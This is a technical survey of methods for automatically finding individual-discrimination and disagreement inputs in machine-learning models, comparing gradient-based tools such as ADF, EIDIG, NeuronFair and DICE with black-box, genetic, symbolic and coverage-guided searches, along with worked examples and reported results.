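In complete runs of both phases on three datasets, ADF found between 6 and 43 times as many distinct discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, and 25 times as many on average. About 41% of the distinct inputs ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 18% for Aequitas. When ADF and symbolic generation each ran for 500 seconds, ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 42.8% and 41.5%, so ADF found more almost entirely because it was faster.

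ADF checks each seed before moving it, so its global phase finds some discriminatory instances without using the gradient. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) reports that, on average across Census Income, a bank marketing dataset and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, 4.1% of random seeds and 11.2% of seeds drawn from clusters were already discriminatory. A better way of choosing seeds raised the average to 41.5% and took under three seconds per thousand seeds. With these seeds, the average number of discriminatory instances found rose from 3,621 to 4,228 for ADF and from 123 to 3,225 for Aequitas, so much of the gap between the two tools in that experiment came from their initial seeds.

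### EIDIG: fewer and cheaper gradients

The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) groups ADF with two of its successors, EIDIG and DICE, as two-phase searches. EIDIG, presented in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), keeps both phases but changes how they obtain and use gradients. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates EIDIG's algorithm step by step.

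EIDIG differentiates the network's output instead of the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, J = −log F, where F is the probability of the label, the two gradients are related by

∇J = −∇F / F.

Since F is positive, every gradient entry has its sign reversed, so descending on F moves the pair in the same direction as ascending on J. This change saves computation without altering any global step. In the local phase, it changes the probabilities slightly because F differs between the two inputs.

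The second change is momentum. At each global step, EIDIG adds the new gradient to half of the accumulated gradient, separately for x and x′, and compares the signs of the two sums. The third change is in the local phase, where EIDIG recomputes the feature probabilities only every five steps, on the assumption that they change little between neighbouring inputs. If a local step yields a pair that no longer violates the property, EIDIG returns to the previous input.

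Zhang, Zhang and Zhang report 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and a speedup of 121%. Later tests support the speedup better than the increase in inputs found. Wang and colleagues ran ADF, EIDIG and their own tool MAFT on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. ADF was clearly slower than the other two, but the number of discriminatory inputs found did not differ statistically significantly among the three. MAFT estimates gradients by raising each feature by one unit and observing the output, and it does as well as EIDIG, which uses exact gradients. Exact gradients therefore appear to add little when features can change only by whole units.

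### NeuronFair: gradients from inside the network

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the gradient from a hidden layer instead of the output. It first runs the network on many pairs that differ only in the protected attribute and records how much each neuron's activation changes on average. It rescales these averages to between 0 and 1 and, for each layer, plots the share of neurons above each threshold. The layer with the largest area under this curve is the most sensitive to the protected attribute. Within that layer, the "biased neurons" are those above the threshold where the curve meets the diagonal. In one example, this threshold is 0.33, and about a third of the neurons exceed it.

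The search then maximises

−Σₖ f ᵏ(x′) log f ᵏ(x),

where f ᵏ is the activation of neuron k and the sum covers the biased neurons plus a random 5% of the layer. NeuronFair redraws the random neurons from time to time so that the search doesn't keep following the same path. It also drops ADF's agreement rule, adding the two gradients and moving each feature by the sign of the sum.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NeuronFair found 122,370 discriminatory inputs for gender on Census Income, while EIDIG found 57,386 and ADF found 33,365. The gain came from the global phase, where 864 of NeuronFair's 1,000 inputs were discriminatory, compared with 404 for EIDIG. Starting from identical local seeds, NeuronFair found only 3% more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG on average over all datasets.

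On COMPAS, where one-hot encoding expands the data to 400 columns, NeuronFair found fewer discriminatory instances than either of the other two methods, and none of the three had a success rate above 2.4%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such sparse encodings make the gradients from the biased neurons less useful. Moving each column by one unit can also select two categories at once or none, so the implementation has to repair the encoding after every step.

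### DICE: all protected values at once

ADF looks for two different decisions. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, a tool for examining how many different outcomes one person can receive as the protected attributes vary. DICE works with a tuple containing every combination of protected values. On Census Income, two sexes, five races and nine age groups make 90 variants of each person.

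DICE runs the network on all m variants and groups their scores, allowing no two scores in a group to differ by more than 0.025. It then maximises

k + (1 − exp(−0.1δ)),

where k is the number of groups and δ the largest distance between them. The second term always stays below 1, so it only breaks ties between people with the same k. To increase k, DICE takes two variants from the largest group, compares their gradients as ADF does and moves the features whose signs agree, in the hope of splitting the group. Whenever k or δ improves, a local phase starts, in which a general-purpose optimiser tries to widen the distance between the lowest and the highest group.

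The grouping also gives a measure of severity. Suppose that there are 16 protected combinations. If all 16 scores fall into one group, the outcome uses 0 bits of protected information. With 16 separate groups it uses log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Between these extremes, Monjezi and colleagues offer two measures, which can rank people differently:

| Sizes of the groups | log₂ k | Shannon measure |
|---|---|---|
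| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.32 | 1.875 |

The Shannon measure is the initial uncertainty about the protected values minus the average uncertainty that remains once the group is known. In the second row, the remaining uncertainty is (8/16)·3 + (4/16)·2 + (2/16)·1 = 2.125 bits, so the measure is 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits. The search uses log₂ k instead, which favours people with many distinct outcomes.

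In one hour on Census Income, DICE raised the number of groups from 14 to 36 and produced about 230,000 test cases. Only six of these reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, and a developer could start with those. However, a large number of groups does not by itself violate individual fairness, because scores in different groups, such as 0.6 and 0.7, may both lead to approval. DICE therefore leaves the search for ordinary violating pairs to its local phase. It took 1.5 seconds on average to find the first pair, compared with 0.03 seconds for Aequitas, but over 15 minutes it found the most discriminatory inputs. For sex on Census Income, it found 79,000, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF.

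### Where the search gets stuck

**Vanishing gradients.** The global phase of ADF uses only the signs of the gradients, so their size doesn't matter unless they are exactly 0. In the networks that Zheng and colleagues test on Census Income, the last hidden layer has four ReLU neurons. Wherever all four output 0, the network's output and the loss are constant, so ADF's direction is 0 for every feature. The search then leaves x unchanged, and the remaining iterations repeat the same calculation. The same happens if the two gradients have opposite signs on every feature. EIDIG's momentum helps only if the search has already found a nonzero gradient elsewhere. NeuronFair avoids the four-neuron layer by starting from an earlier, wider one, and its derivatives pass through fewer layers to reach the input. A tester can log how often the direction is all zeros, and when it is, restart from another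 seed or change a few features at random.

**Local optima.** Suppose that the score of a refused applicant rises with u, peaks below the approval threshold, falls, and rises past the threshold only much later. ADF steps over the peak, then moves back and forth across it until its iterations run out. Momentum can carry the search a little further. EIDIG halves the old gradient at each step, so if the slope was c for many steps, it has accumulated c(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2c. At the first point beyond the peak, where the slope is −c′, the sum becomes c − c′, so the search continues only if c′ is smaller than c. At the second point the sum is (c − c′)/2 − c′, so c′ must be below c/3. NeuronFair keeps only a tenth of the old gradient at each global step, so it stops at the first point unless c′ is below c/9. Its random choice of neurons is more likely than its momentum to help it escape the local optimum.

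ADF moves in whole-number steps, so, like the margin search with steps of 0.8, it can jump over the violating interval of the credit model, for example from u = 4.2 to 5.2. The risk grows with the number of features because ADF moves all the agreeing ones at once. If five features each change the score by 0.3, one step changes it by 1.5, three times the gap of 0.5 between the two applicants. In their paper on ADF, Zhang and colleagues warn that large steps can miss violations and that small ones may never reach any. They recommend a step of one unit for categorical features and leave the step size for other data open.

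When both decisions flip in the same step, the program can go back and make the changes one feature at a time, checking the pair after each. It will find a violation unless both inputs flip at the same change, and this takes two extra runs of the network per changed feature. Finer steps don't help with categories that have no natural order. If 3 stands for teacher and 4 for nurse, the gradient measures how the output changes just above 3, where no occupation exists.

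The local phase can produce many near-identical finds because it stays close to its seed and is most likely to change the features that matter least. In the Census Income example, about six in ten draws would change only the weekly hours if the probabilities stayed the same. Thousands of finds can therefore be instances of one fault at slightly different working hours. Zheng and colleagues remove exact duplicates, but this leaves the near-identical finds in place. They also observe that small gradients make the generated inputs more alike, which is one reason NeuronFair uses random neurons.

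### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

The default of up to ten global steps per seed and 1,000 local steps per find divides the effort poorly. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three gradient methods a fixed budget of 100,000 local steps and varied the number of global finds used as starting points. With 500 starting points and 200 steps each, ADF found 27,525 discriminatory inputs, compared with 17,694 with 100 starting points and 1,000 steps each. EIDIG and NeuronFair improved by similar proportions. The budget did not include the computation needed for the extra global finds, which are hard for these methods to obtain because each seed yields at most one.

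The same study tested networks that developers had already tried to make fairer, which earlier papers had mostly neglected. One repair method trains the network on additional copies of each record with the protected attribute changed and the label kept. From 1,000 seeds, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair averaged 361, 434 and 441 global finds on ordinary networks, but only 63, 59 and 112 on networks repaired this way. Many violations remained in the repaired networks, where GRFT, a genetic search proposed by Quan and colleagues that needs only the network's outputs, found 2,652 from the same number of seeds. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which give gradient search less guidance.

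GRFT also found more than the gradient methods in most other tests, though EIDIG found more for age on the bank data (257,761 to 138,389). A complete run on ordinary networks took GRFT 68 seconds, compared with about 11,500 for EIDIG and 40,600 for ADF. Part of this difference comes from how the tools are written. GRFT processes its local seeds in batches and the gradient tools do not, although they could, because neural network software can compute gradients for a whole batch of pairs at once.

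The rankings among the gradient methods themselves have not held up from one paper to the next. These are the numbers of discriminatory inputs that three papers report for gender on Census Income:

| Test | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 1,000 seeds | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 | not tested |
| Monjezi and colleagues, 15 minutes | 18,200 | not tested | 21,600 | 79,000 |
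| Quan and colleagues, 1,000 seeds | 50,331 | 57,130 | 22,366 | not tested |

NeuronFair ranks first in one comparison and last in the other. Each group trained its own network, and their settings differ. Zheng and colleagues list 40 global steps per seed, while Quan and colleagues list ten. Quan and colleagues left DICE out of their main comparison because it took more than four times as long and found only slightly more cases. The published counts are therefore a poor basis for choosing among these tools, and a tester has good reason to run more than one on the network in question.

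*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) builds the two-phase search into an extension for Visual Studio Code. When a developer right-clicks on a data file, the extension trains a small network on it, searches that network by gradient ascent, and then searches near the best point by adding random noise. The analysis takes about 12 seconds, plus 77 seconds of training on the first run. The pairs it finds are violations by this substitute network, so the developer has to run them on the real model to check whether they are violations there too.

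FairLint-DL also scores people differently from DICE, although it uses the same name for the score. It averages the predicted probabilities over all protected values and takes the entropy of the average. This entropy is high whenever the network is uncertain, even if the protected attributes make no difference. If the network predicts 50% for every variant of a person, the score is 1 bit, the maximum, whereas DICE would put all the variants in one group and report 0. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, FairLint-DL counts anyone whose average prediction is between roughly 1.3% and 98.7% as discriminated against. This casts doubt on its finding that 96% of the people sampled from Census Income, and all of those from a German credit dataset, suffer discrimination. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions would fix the error, because the score would then be 0 exactly when all variants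 get the same prediction.

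## Evolutionary and other black-box search

A black-box search only requires the tester to choose inputs and observe outputs, so it can be used where a gradient search cannot. A gradient search needs the network's weights, which a bank cannot see if it rents its credit model through a web service. Gradient search is also unsuitable for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, because the forest's output changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

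How well the outputs can guide the search depends on what the model returns. A probability shows whether a change moves an applicant towards the decision boundary. A bare decision does not, but if the model refuses one applicant and approves another, a boundary must lie between them. Suppose the tester knows that the credit model refuses u = 1 and approves u = 8, both with p = 0. The tester can repeatedly halve the gap and try both values of p at each midpoint. The midpoints are 4.5, 6.25, 5.375 and 4.9375, and the last one is a violation. If the violating interval were only 0.0005 wide, 14 halvings would be enough to find it, whereas random draws of u would take 20,000 attempts on average. With many features, the line between the two applicants may cross the boundary at a place where the protected attribute makes no difference, so the tester should repeat the procedure with other applicants.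 (LIMI also probes near an estimated boundary, but among inputs produced by a generative network.)

### Random sampling and learned probabilities

Themis, the earliest of these tools, does not guide its search. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced it in *Fairness Testing* (2017), which has the same title as the survey mentioned earlier. Themis takes a description of the valid inputs, draws feature values at random and runs the model with different protected values. If a share q of the valid inputs is discriminatory, finding the first one takes 1/q draws on average. This explains why Galhotra and colleagues found Themis more efficient on systems that discriminate more. Random draws also allow the tester to estimate q, which a guided search cannot do directly because it concentrates on regions where violations seem more likely.

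*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which makes more use of each discriminatory input it finds. It samples inputs at random until it has some discriminatory ones, then looks for more nearby by changing their unprotected features. As it does so, it raises the probability of choosing a feature whenever changing that feature produces another discriminatory input. For example, if changing applicants' weekly hours usually does this, Aequitas will change the hours more often.

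These probabilities are the same for every input, so they cannot reflect that a feature may hardly matter for one applicant but decide the outcome for another. Wang and colleagues add that the search keeps reinforcing its past successes and so revisits the same paths. The share of generated inputs that are discriminatory varies widely. Udeshi and colleagues report up to 70%. In *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured 63% for age on Census Income with a random forest, but only 0.13% for age on the bank data with a support vector machine.

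*Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) describes later tools that changed one phase or the other. CGFT replaces the random start with combinatorial testing, which systematically covers combinations of feature values. KOSEI keeps the random start but changes the features in sequence instead of picking them at random.

### Symbolic generation

Symbolic execution tests ordinary programs by recording the conditions that a run meets at each branch, negating one of them, and using a constraint solver to find an input that takes the other branch. A black-box model has no visible branches, so *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) takes the conditions from a decision tree. It builds the tree with LIME, which explains a single decision by running the model on many inputs close to the original one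 and fitting a simple model, here the tree, to the results. The path that the original input takes through the tree provides the conditions.

Suppose the tree refuses an applicant because income is below 3,000, savings are below 2,000 and the job is unskilled. The undirected search negates each condition in turn, keeps the conditions before it and drops those after it. This gives three queries for the solver:

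- income of at least 3,000
- income below 3,000 and savings of at least 2,000
- income below 3,000, savings below 2,000 and a skilled job

Once the algorithm finds a discriminatory applicant, it starts a directed search. This search negates only conditions in which the tree has little confidence, since these probably have little effect on the decision, and keeps all the others. Neither search changes conditions on protected attributes. The algorithm tries candidates from the directed search first, then records from the training data, then candidates from the undirected search.

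Agarwal and colleagues compared symbolic generation with Themis on logistic regression models for 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, after removing duplicate tests from Themis's output. On average, 30.3% of the inputs from symbolic generation were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis. In their breakdown of 3,638 discriminatory inputs, 3,575 came from the directed search around earlier finds, 59 from the training records and four from the undirected search.

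The undirected search had few chances because it came last in the order. But when Agarwal and colleagues turned off the directed search and put the undirected search first, it found only 18 violations in 999 attempts for age on the German credit data. Testing 1,000 training records found 70. On a fraud dataset, symbolic generation found no violations in 656 inputs, so the directed search had no starting point. Themis found three in 999.

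### ExpGA: a genetic search from explained seeds

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes more copies of the better ones, and then recombines and alters them. ExpGA, the tool of Fan and colleagues, applies this to individual discrimination. It needs the model's predicted probabilities but no gradients, and it works as follows on tabular data:

1. Explain the decision for each record with LIME, which ranks the features by their influence.
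2. Keep the record as a seed if the protected feature ranks high enough.
3. Put all the seeds into the initial population. A chromosome is one person's complete list of feature values, and each value is a gene.
4. Compute the fitness of every person in the population.
5. Draw a new population of the same size, choosing each person with a probability proportional to fitness.
6. For crossover, pair people at random and swap a run of neighbouring features between them, at a rate of 0.9.
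7. For mutation, replace each unprotected value with another valid one, with probability 0.05.
8. Run every person with different protected values, record those whose decision changes, and return to step 4.

To set the threshold in step 2, Fan and colleagues explain the model's predictions for 100 records and choose the rank that the protected feature reaches in about a fifth of them. For Census Income this is rank 7 of 13, so a record can be a seed even if the protected feature is not among the strongest influences on its prediction. The idea is that a record for which gender already matters somewhat will need only small changes to become discriminatory.

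The fitness of a person x is

fit(x) = |P(x′) − P(x″)|,

where x′ and x″ are copies of x with different protected values and P is the predicted probability of one fixed label. This is a gap between outputs, which earlier proved useless for the credit model because its two scores always differ by 0.5. Probabilities behave differently. If a sigmoid converts the scores, the gap is widest in the middle of the violating interval:

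| u | P with p = 0 | P with p = 1 | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 16.6% |
| 4.75 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.124 | 72.8% |
| 8 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.018 | 10.6% |

The last column gives each applicant's chance of being picked on each draw from a population of these three. The sigmoid flattens the output far from the boundary, which hinders gradient search but here makes selection favour applicants near the boundary.

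The fitness can still be higher for a person whose two copies get the same decision than for one whose copies get different decisions. If the model gives one person's copies probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, it approves both, and the fitness is 0.40. If it gives another person's copies 0.51 and 0.49, the decisions differ, but the fitness is only 0.02. ExpGA would record the second person as a violation but be 20 times less likely to select that person for the next generation. A violation margin would rank the two correctly without extra runs.

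Crossover lets ExpGA make larger changes to an input than the local search of ADF, which changes one feature by one unit at a time. In an example by Fan and colleagues, crossover swaps one person's job and the value next to it, "lawyer" and 1, with another person's "teacher" and 3. An implementation should save both fragments before swapping them, because the published pseudocode, read literally, overwrites the first person's fragment before copying it, so the second person keeps their own values.

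For text, the genes are words. Swapping fragments between unrelated reviews would produce nonsense, so ExpGA builds a separate population from each seed. Each population contains the original text and 20 copies with words replaced by similar ones.

Fan and colleagues gave each tool one hour on the same fully connected networks. These are their results for gender on Census Income:

| Tool | Discriminatory inputs found | Success rate | Seconds per find |
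|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGA | 141,049 | 28.7% | 0.03 |
| ADF | 24,974 | 21.5% | 0.14 |
| Aequitas | 1,797 | 2.1% | 2.00 |
| Symbolic generation | 871 | 12.3% | 4.13 |

Across all tabular datasets and three kinds of model, ExpGA averaged a success rate of 49% and took about 0.2 seconds to find each violation. It also worked on the random forests and support vector machines, where ADF could not run. Symbolic generation had a higher success rate for age on the bank data (68.6%, against 57.9% for ExpGA), but found only a tenth as many violations in the hour. On text, ExpGA's success rate was between 1.5% and 5.7%, and each violation took from 2 to 119 seconds to find, because few words can replace another without spoiling the sentence.

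The genetic algorithm accounts for much of this performance. When Fan and colleagues kept the seeds but searched from them at random instead of using the genetic algorithm, the success rate never exceeded 6%. However, the explanations are expensive if the tester pays for each run of the model. LIME uses 5,000 samples per explanation by default, so explaining 1,000 records takes five million runs.

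Other optimisers can replace the genetic algorithm. Mamman and colleagues list particle swarms, used to find the groups that a recommender system treats best and worst, and reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for producing discriminatory inputs. HyFair uses simulated annealing.

### DiffChaser: where a compressed network disagrees

Developers often compress a network before installing it on a phone, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed network should give every input the same label as the original. This property compares two runs on the same input, one through each network, and an input violates it if the networks label it differently. Ordinary test data rarely contains such an input, because the networks agree on almost all inputs.

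In 2019, Xie, Ma and colleagues introduced DiffChaser, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for inputs that a network and its compressed version label differently. It starts from altered copies of an input, combines and mutates them, and favours those for which the network's highest class probabilities are close together. These inputs tend to be near the decision boundary, where most disagreements occur because compression usually moves the boundary only slightly. After each round, DiffChaser runs both networks on the candidates and compares their labels.

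Suppose compression lowers the credit model's threshold for p = 0 from 5 to 4.9. The two versions then disagree for u above 4.9 and up to 5. For an applicant with u = 2, the original model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and approval 0.05. For one with u = 4.8, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the search ranks the second applicant higher. A mutation that adds 0.15 brings u to 4.95, where the original model refuses and the compressed model approves.

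Uncertainty is only an indirect guide, because it is equally high where compression has left the decision boundary unchanged. If both networks return scores, the tester can use a violation margin instead. When the tester is looking for an input that the original refuses and the compressed model approves, this margin is the smaller of the compressed model's score and the negative of the original's score.

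### MAFT: gradients from output differences

If the model returns probabilities, a tester can estimate the gradient and keep the rest of a gradient search. MAFT does this with the algorithm of EIDIG. For each feature i, it raises that feature by h and computes

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, a step of h = 0.001 gives 4.001, close to the true slope of 4.

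Estimating a gradient takes n + 1 runs of the network for an input with n features. Each global step needs gradients at both inputs of the pair, so it takes 2(n + 1) runs, plus those that check for a violation. The gradients therefore take 26 runs per step for the 12-feature version of Census Income and 276 for a medical dataset with 137 features. The local phase updates its gradients only every five steps, so for Census Income they take about five runs per step on average.

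MAFT sends all n changed inputs through the network as one batch, so it takes about as long as computing an exact gradient. A service that charges for each input will still bill for all n, which can make a test unaffordable. Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis developed the tool in *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* because thousands of model calls are slow and expensive.

Wang and colleagues tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. With h at 10⁻⁶ or below, MAFT did worse than ADF because rounding hides such small changes in the output. The results were stable from just above 10⁻⁵ upwards, although the success rate dropped at 10. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1, the smallest change that their coded features allow. At that setting, the estimate measures the effect of a change that the search could make, such as from one job code to the next, which an exact gradient does not. However, the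 published algorithm does not clip the changed inputs, so for a feature at its maximum it measures the effect of an invalid value.

In the comparison described earlier, MAFT found 7.9% more discriminatory inputs than ADF and 5.6% more than EIDIG, but the three did not differ significantly in effectiveness. MAFT was 71% faster than ADF and 16% slower than EIDIG. It found almost 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, although Aequitas took less time to find each one. A test on 14 combinations could have missed a modest difference in effectiveness, but the estimated gradients were also close in direction to the exact ones, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 on most datasets (1 means the same direction).

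The method needs the model's output probabilities. If the model returns only decisions, Wang and colleagues suggest assigning probability 1 to the chosen label. In the credit model at u = 2, raising u by 1 would then leave the probabilities unchanged, so the estimate would be 0 and the search would stall until it was within one unit of the boundary.

### Testing monotonicity on a model of the model

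Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, replace the black box with a model that a solver can check completely. Their method, verification-based testing, repeats four steps:

1. Run the black box on a set of inputs and fit a decision tree to its answers.
2. Translate the tree and the negated property into logical constraints, and ask a solver for a violating pair.
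3. Run the black box on this pair. If the pair violates monotonicity there too, report it.
4. Otherwise the pair is spurious. Add its two inputs to the training data with the answers of the black box, fit the tree again and return to step 2.

Suppose the black box approves people more readily as their income rises, but the tree has a leaf that wrongly refuses people with incomes between 7,000 and 8,000. The solver may return one person with an income of 6,000, whom the tree approves, and an otherwise identical person with an income of 7,500, whom it refuses. The black box approves both, so the attempt fails. It still improves the search, because the next tree probably won't have the faulty leaf once these two answers are in its training data.

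The opposite error does not correct itself. If the black box rejects people in a narrow band of incomes that contains no training inputs, the tree will have no leaf for that band. The solver then proves that the tree is monotone, but this does not establish whether the black box is, so the tester has to report "unknown".

In experiments on 90 black-box models, Sharma and Wehrheim found that this approach could be more effective and efficient than adaptive random testing, which spreads its inputs far apart, and property-based testing, which generates inputs and checks the property on each. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* applies the same method to fairness, where the solver looks for two people who differ only in a protected attribute. Symbolic generation also solves constraints from a tree, but each tree describes the neighbourhood of one input, and the method does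 not use failed predictions to correct the tree.

### Causally guided perturbation

Most of these tools initially treat all unprotected features as equally promising. Du and Chen (2025) observe in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* that a protected feature often affects a decision jointly with one particular other feature, as age does with marital status. Their framework, CausalFT, finds this other feature and uses it to guide an existing generator, which can be gradient-based or black-box.

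CausalFT estimates a causal graph from the training data. It then selects the feature with the largest estimated causal effect among those that the protected feature directly influences. It relaxes the definition of a pair so that the two people may differ in this feature as well as the protected one. The generator changes only the remaining features.

Some of the resulting pairs do not violate individual fairness, so CausalFT tries to repair them. In one example, the generator produced a separated man and a married woman who received different decisions. CausalFT then found a married man in the test data who matched the woman in everything except gender, and the model also gave these two different decisions. In Du and Chen's counts, 13% to 23% of the pairs needed repair, and about four in five of these repairs succeeded. Requiring the partner to be a real record makes the pair more realistic,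 but a tester who needs only a violation could change the woman's gender and run the model again, even if the data contains no matching person.

Du and Chen ran six generators, including ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, symbolic generation and ExpGA, on four models and eight datasets with 18 protected features in total. With three fairness measures, this made 1,296 comparisons. CausalFT improved the generator in 1,209 of them, or 93%. In 64% of the comparisons it beat a version that selected the companion feature by correlation, and in another 34% the two did about equally well. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds of running time.

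Only one of the three measures counts individual discrimination, so two thirds of the comparisons concern differences between groups. The gains in individual discrimination are moderate. In an example that Du and Chen highlight, NeuronFair found 3,440 discriminatory inputs out of 10,000 with CausalFT, compared with 3,020 without it. For gender on Census Income with a five-layer network, CausalFT raised ADF's success rate from 27.2% to 28.4% but lowered ExpGA's from 26.7% to 24.9%.

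### When black-box search beats gradients

The table compares the methods by the access they need and by their main cost.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Best reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Decisions | 1/q draws per find on average | Estimating how common violations are |
| Aequitas | Decisions | Many repeated inputs | A quick first test |
| Symbolic generation | Decisions | A local tree and solver calls for each input | Expanding a known violation |
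| ExpGA | Probabilities | Explanations for the seeds | Many finds on any kind of model |
| DiffChaser | Probabilities, and labels from both networks | A population for each starting input | Checking a compressed network |
| MAFT | Probabilities | 2(n + 1) runs per global step | Few features and no access to weights |
| Verification-based testing | Decisions | Refitting and solving after each spurious pair | Monotonicity |
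| CausalFT | Training data and a generator | Up to 270 extra seconds | Improving a generator already in use |

Black-box search is the natural choice for models without useful gradients, such as random forests. On neural networks, how it compares with gradient-based search depends on whether the budget limits time or the number of inputs. With an hour per tool, ExpGA found more violations than ADF in all six of Fan and colleagues' comparisons. When Du and Chen had every tool generate 10,000 distinct inputs, ADF and EIDIG had higher success rates than ExpGA on the five-layer network for all three protected features of Census Income. For race, the rates were 33.6% for ADF, 36.2% for EIDIG and 22.2% for ExpGA. ExpGA's advantage is therefore its speed in producing and checking candidates.

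Black-box search has a clearer advantage on networks that developers have already made fairer. On these networks, the genetic search GRFT found many times more violations than the gradient tools did. A tester with full access to such a network should therefore run a genetic search even if a gradient search has found almost nothing.

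## Search guided by coverage and by execution paths

Gradient and genetic searches often return many nearly identical results. Coverage-guided search instead favours inputs that trigger internal behaviour in the network that no earlier test has triggered. Concolic search uses a constraint solver to compute an input that follows a new execution path through the network. Both come from methods for testing ordinary software.

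### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, called a corpus, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it at random.
3. Run the program on the result, and report the input if the run reveals a fault.
4. Add the input to the corpus if the run reached code that no earlier run had reached.

Step 4 lets small changes accumulate, because an input that reaches a new branch becomes a starting point for further mutations even if it reveals no fault.

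Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because nearly every input runs through the same matrix multiplications. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten random inputs executed all the code of each of their 15 networks. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. (The paper's formula requires the output to exceed t on every input. Coverage would then fall as tests are added, so an implementation should follow the paper's text instead.) With t = 0.75 and outputs scaled to between 0 and 1, ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

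The threshold largely determines how hard the measure is to satisfy. At t = 0, 25 random images of handwritten digits activate nearly every neuron of a small classifier. At t = 0.75, the full test set of 10,000 digits activates only 58% to 84% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' three networks for classifying digits. Faults can remain after full coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports wrong behaviour in corner cases found after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

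### DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

DeepXplore looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. It starts from a seed x that all the networks assign to the same class c. It then picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated yet, both at random, and uses gradient ascent to maximise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms push network j away from c while holding the others there, and the last term activates the neuron. The ascent ends when the networks disagree. After each gradient computation, DeepXplore adjusts the step so that the input stays realistic. For example, one setting for images only allows it to brighten or darken all pixels by the same amount. In this way it found a driving network that steers left on one image and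 right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term by switching it off. In three experiments with 2,000 digits each, the search found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the term, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. They accept this loss of 10% to 14% because the inputs found with the term were more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between each input and its seed. A greater distance shows that the images changed more, but not that they expose different faults. The term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point.

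*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) keeps the fuzzing loop but changes the definition of coverage. It records a vector of activations for each input, often just the class scores or the layer before them. A mutated input joins the corpus if its vector is farther than a distance L from the nearest vector already there. L has to suit the network, because if it is too small, almost every input counts as new and coverage gives no guidance, and if it is too large, the corpus stops growing. TensorFuzz also mutates recently added inputs more often than older ones.

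In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow searched for disagreements between a digit classifier and its quantised version, which stores and computes the same numbers with 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave identical labels to all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value, and found a disagreement for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. The comparison supports coverage guidance over no guidance, but they did not compare it with a search on the violation margin, which DiffChaser's setting would also allow.

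DeepXplore can have trouble finding disagreements between very similar networks. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on data that differed in one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the data differed in 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average.

### From two networks to two runs

DeepXplore and the quantisation experiment compare two networks on one input, whereas individual fairness and global robustness compare one network's outputs on two inputs. For fairness, the tester can convert the second form into the first by fixing the protected values. The credit model with p = 0 and the same model with p = 1 are then two functions of u, and either tool can search for a u on which they disagree. For global robustness, both functions take the pair (x, d), and one returns f(x) while the other returns f(clip(x + d)).

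Fuzzers for ordinary programs already work this way. *DifFuzz* (2018) looks for programs whose running time or memory use leaks a secret. It runs the program twice, with the same public input but different secrets, and searches for inputs that maximise the difference in running time or memory use. If the public input stands for the unprotected features and the secret for the protected ones, the two runs' inputs meet the input condition of individual fairness. *QFuzz* (2021) extends the method to K secrets. It groups the K measurements into distinguishable classes and tries to increase the number of classes and the distance between them, much as DICE does with the scores of one person's variants.

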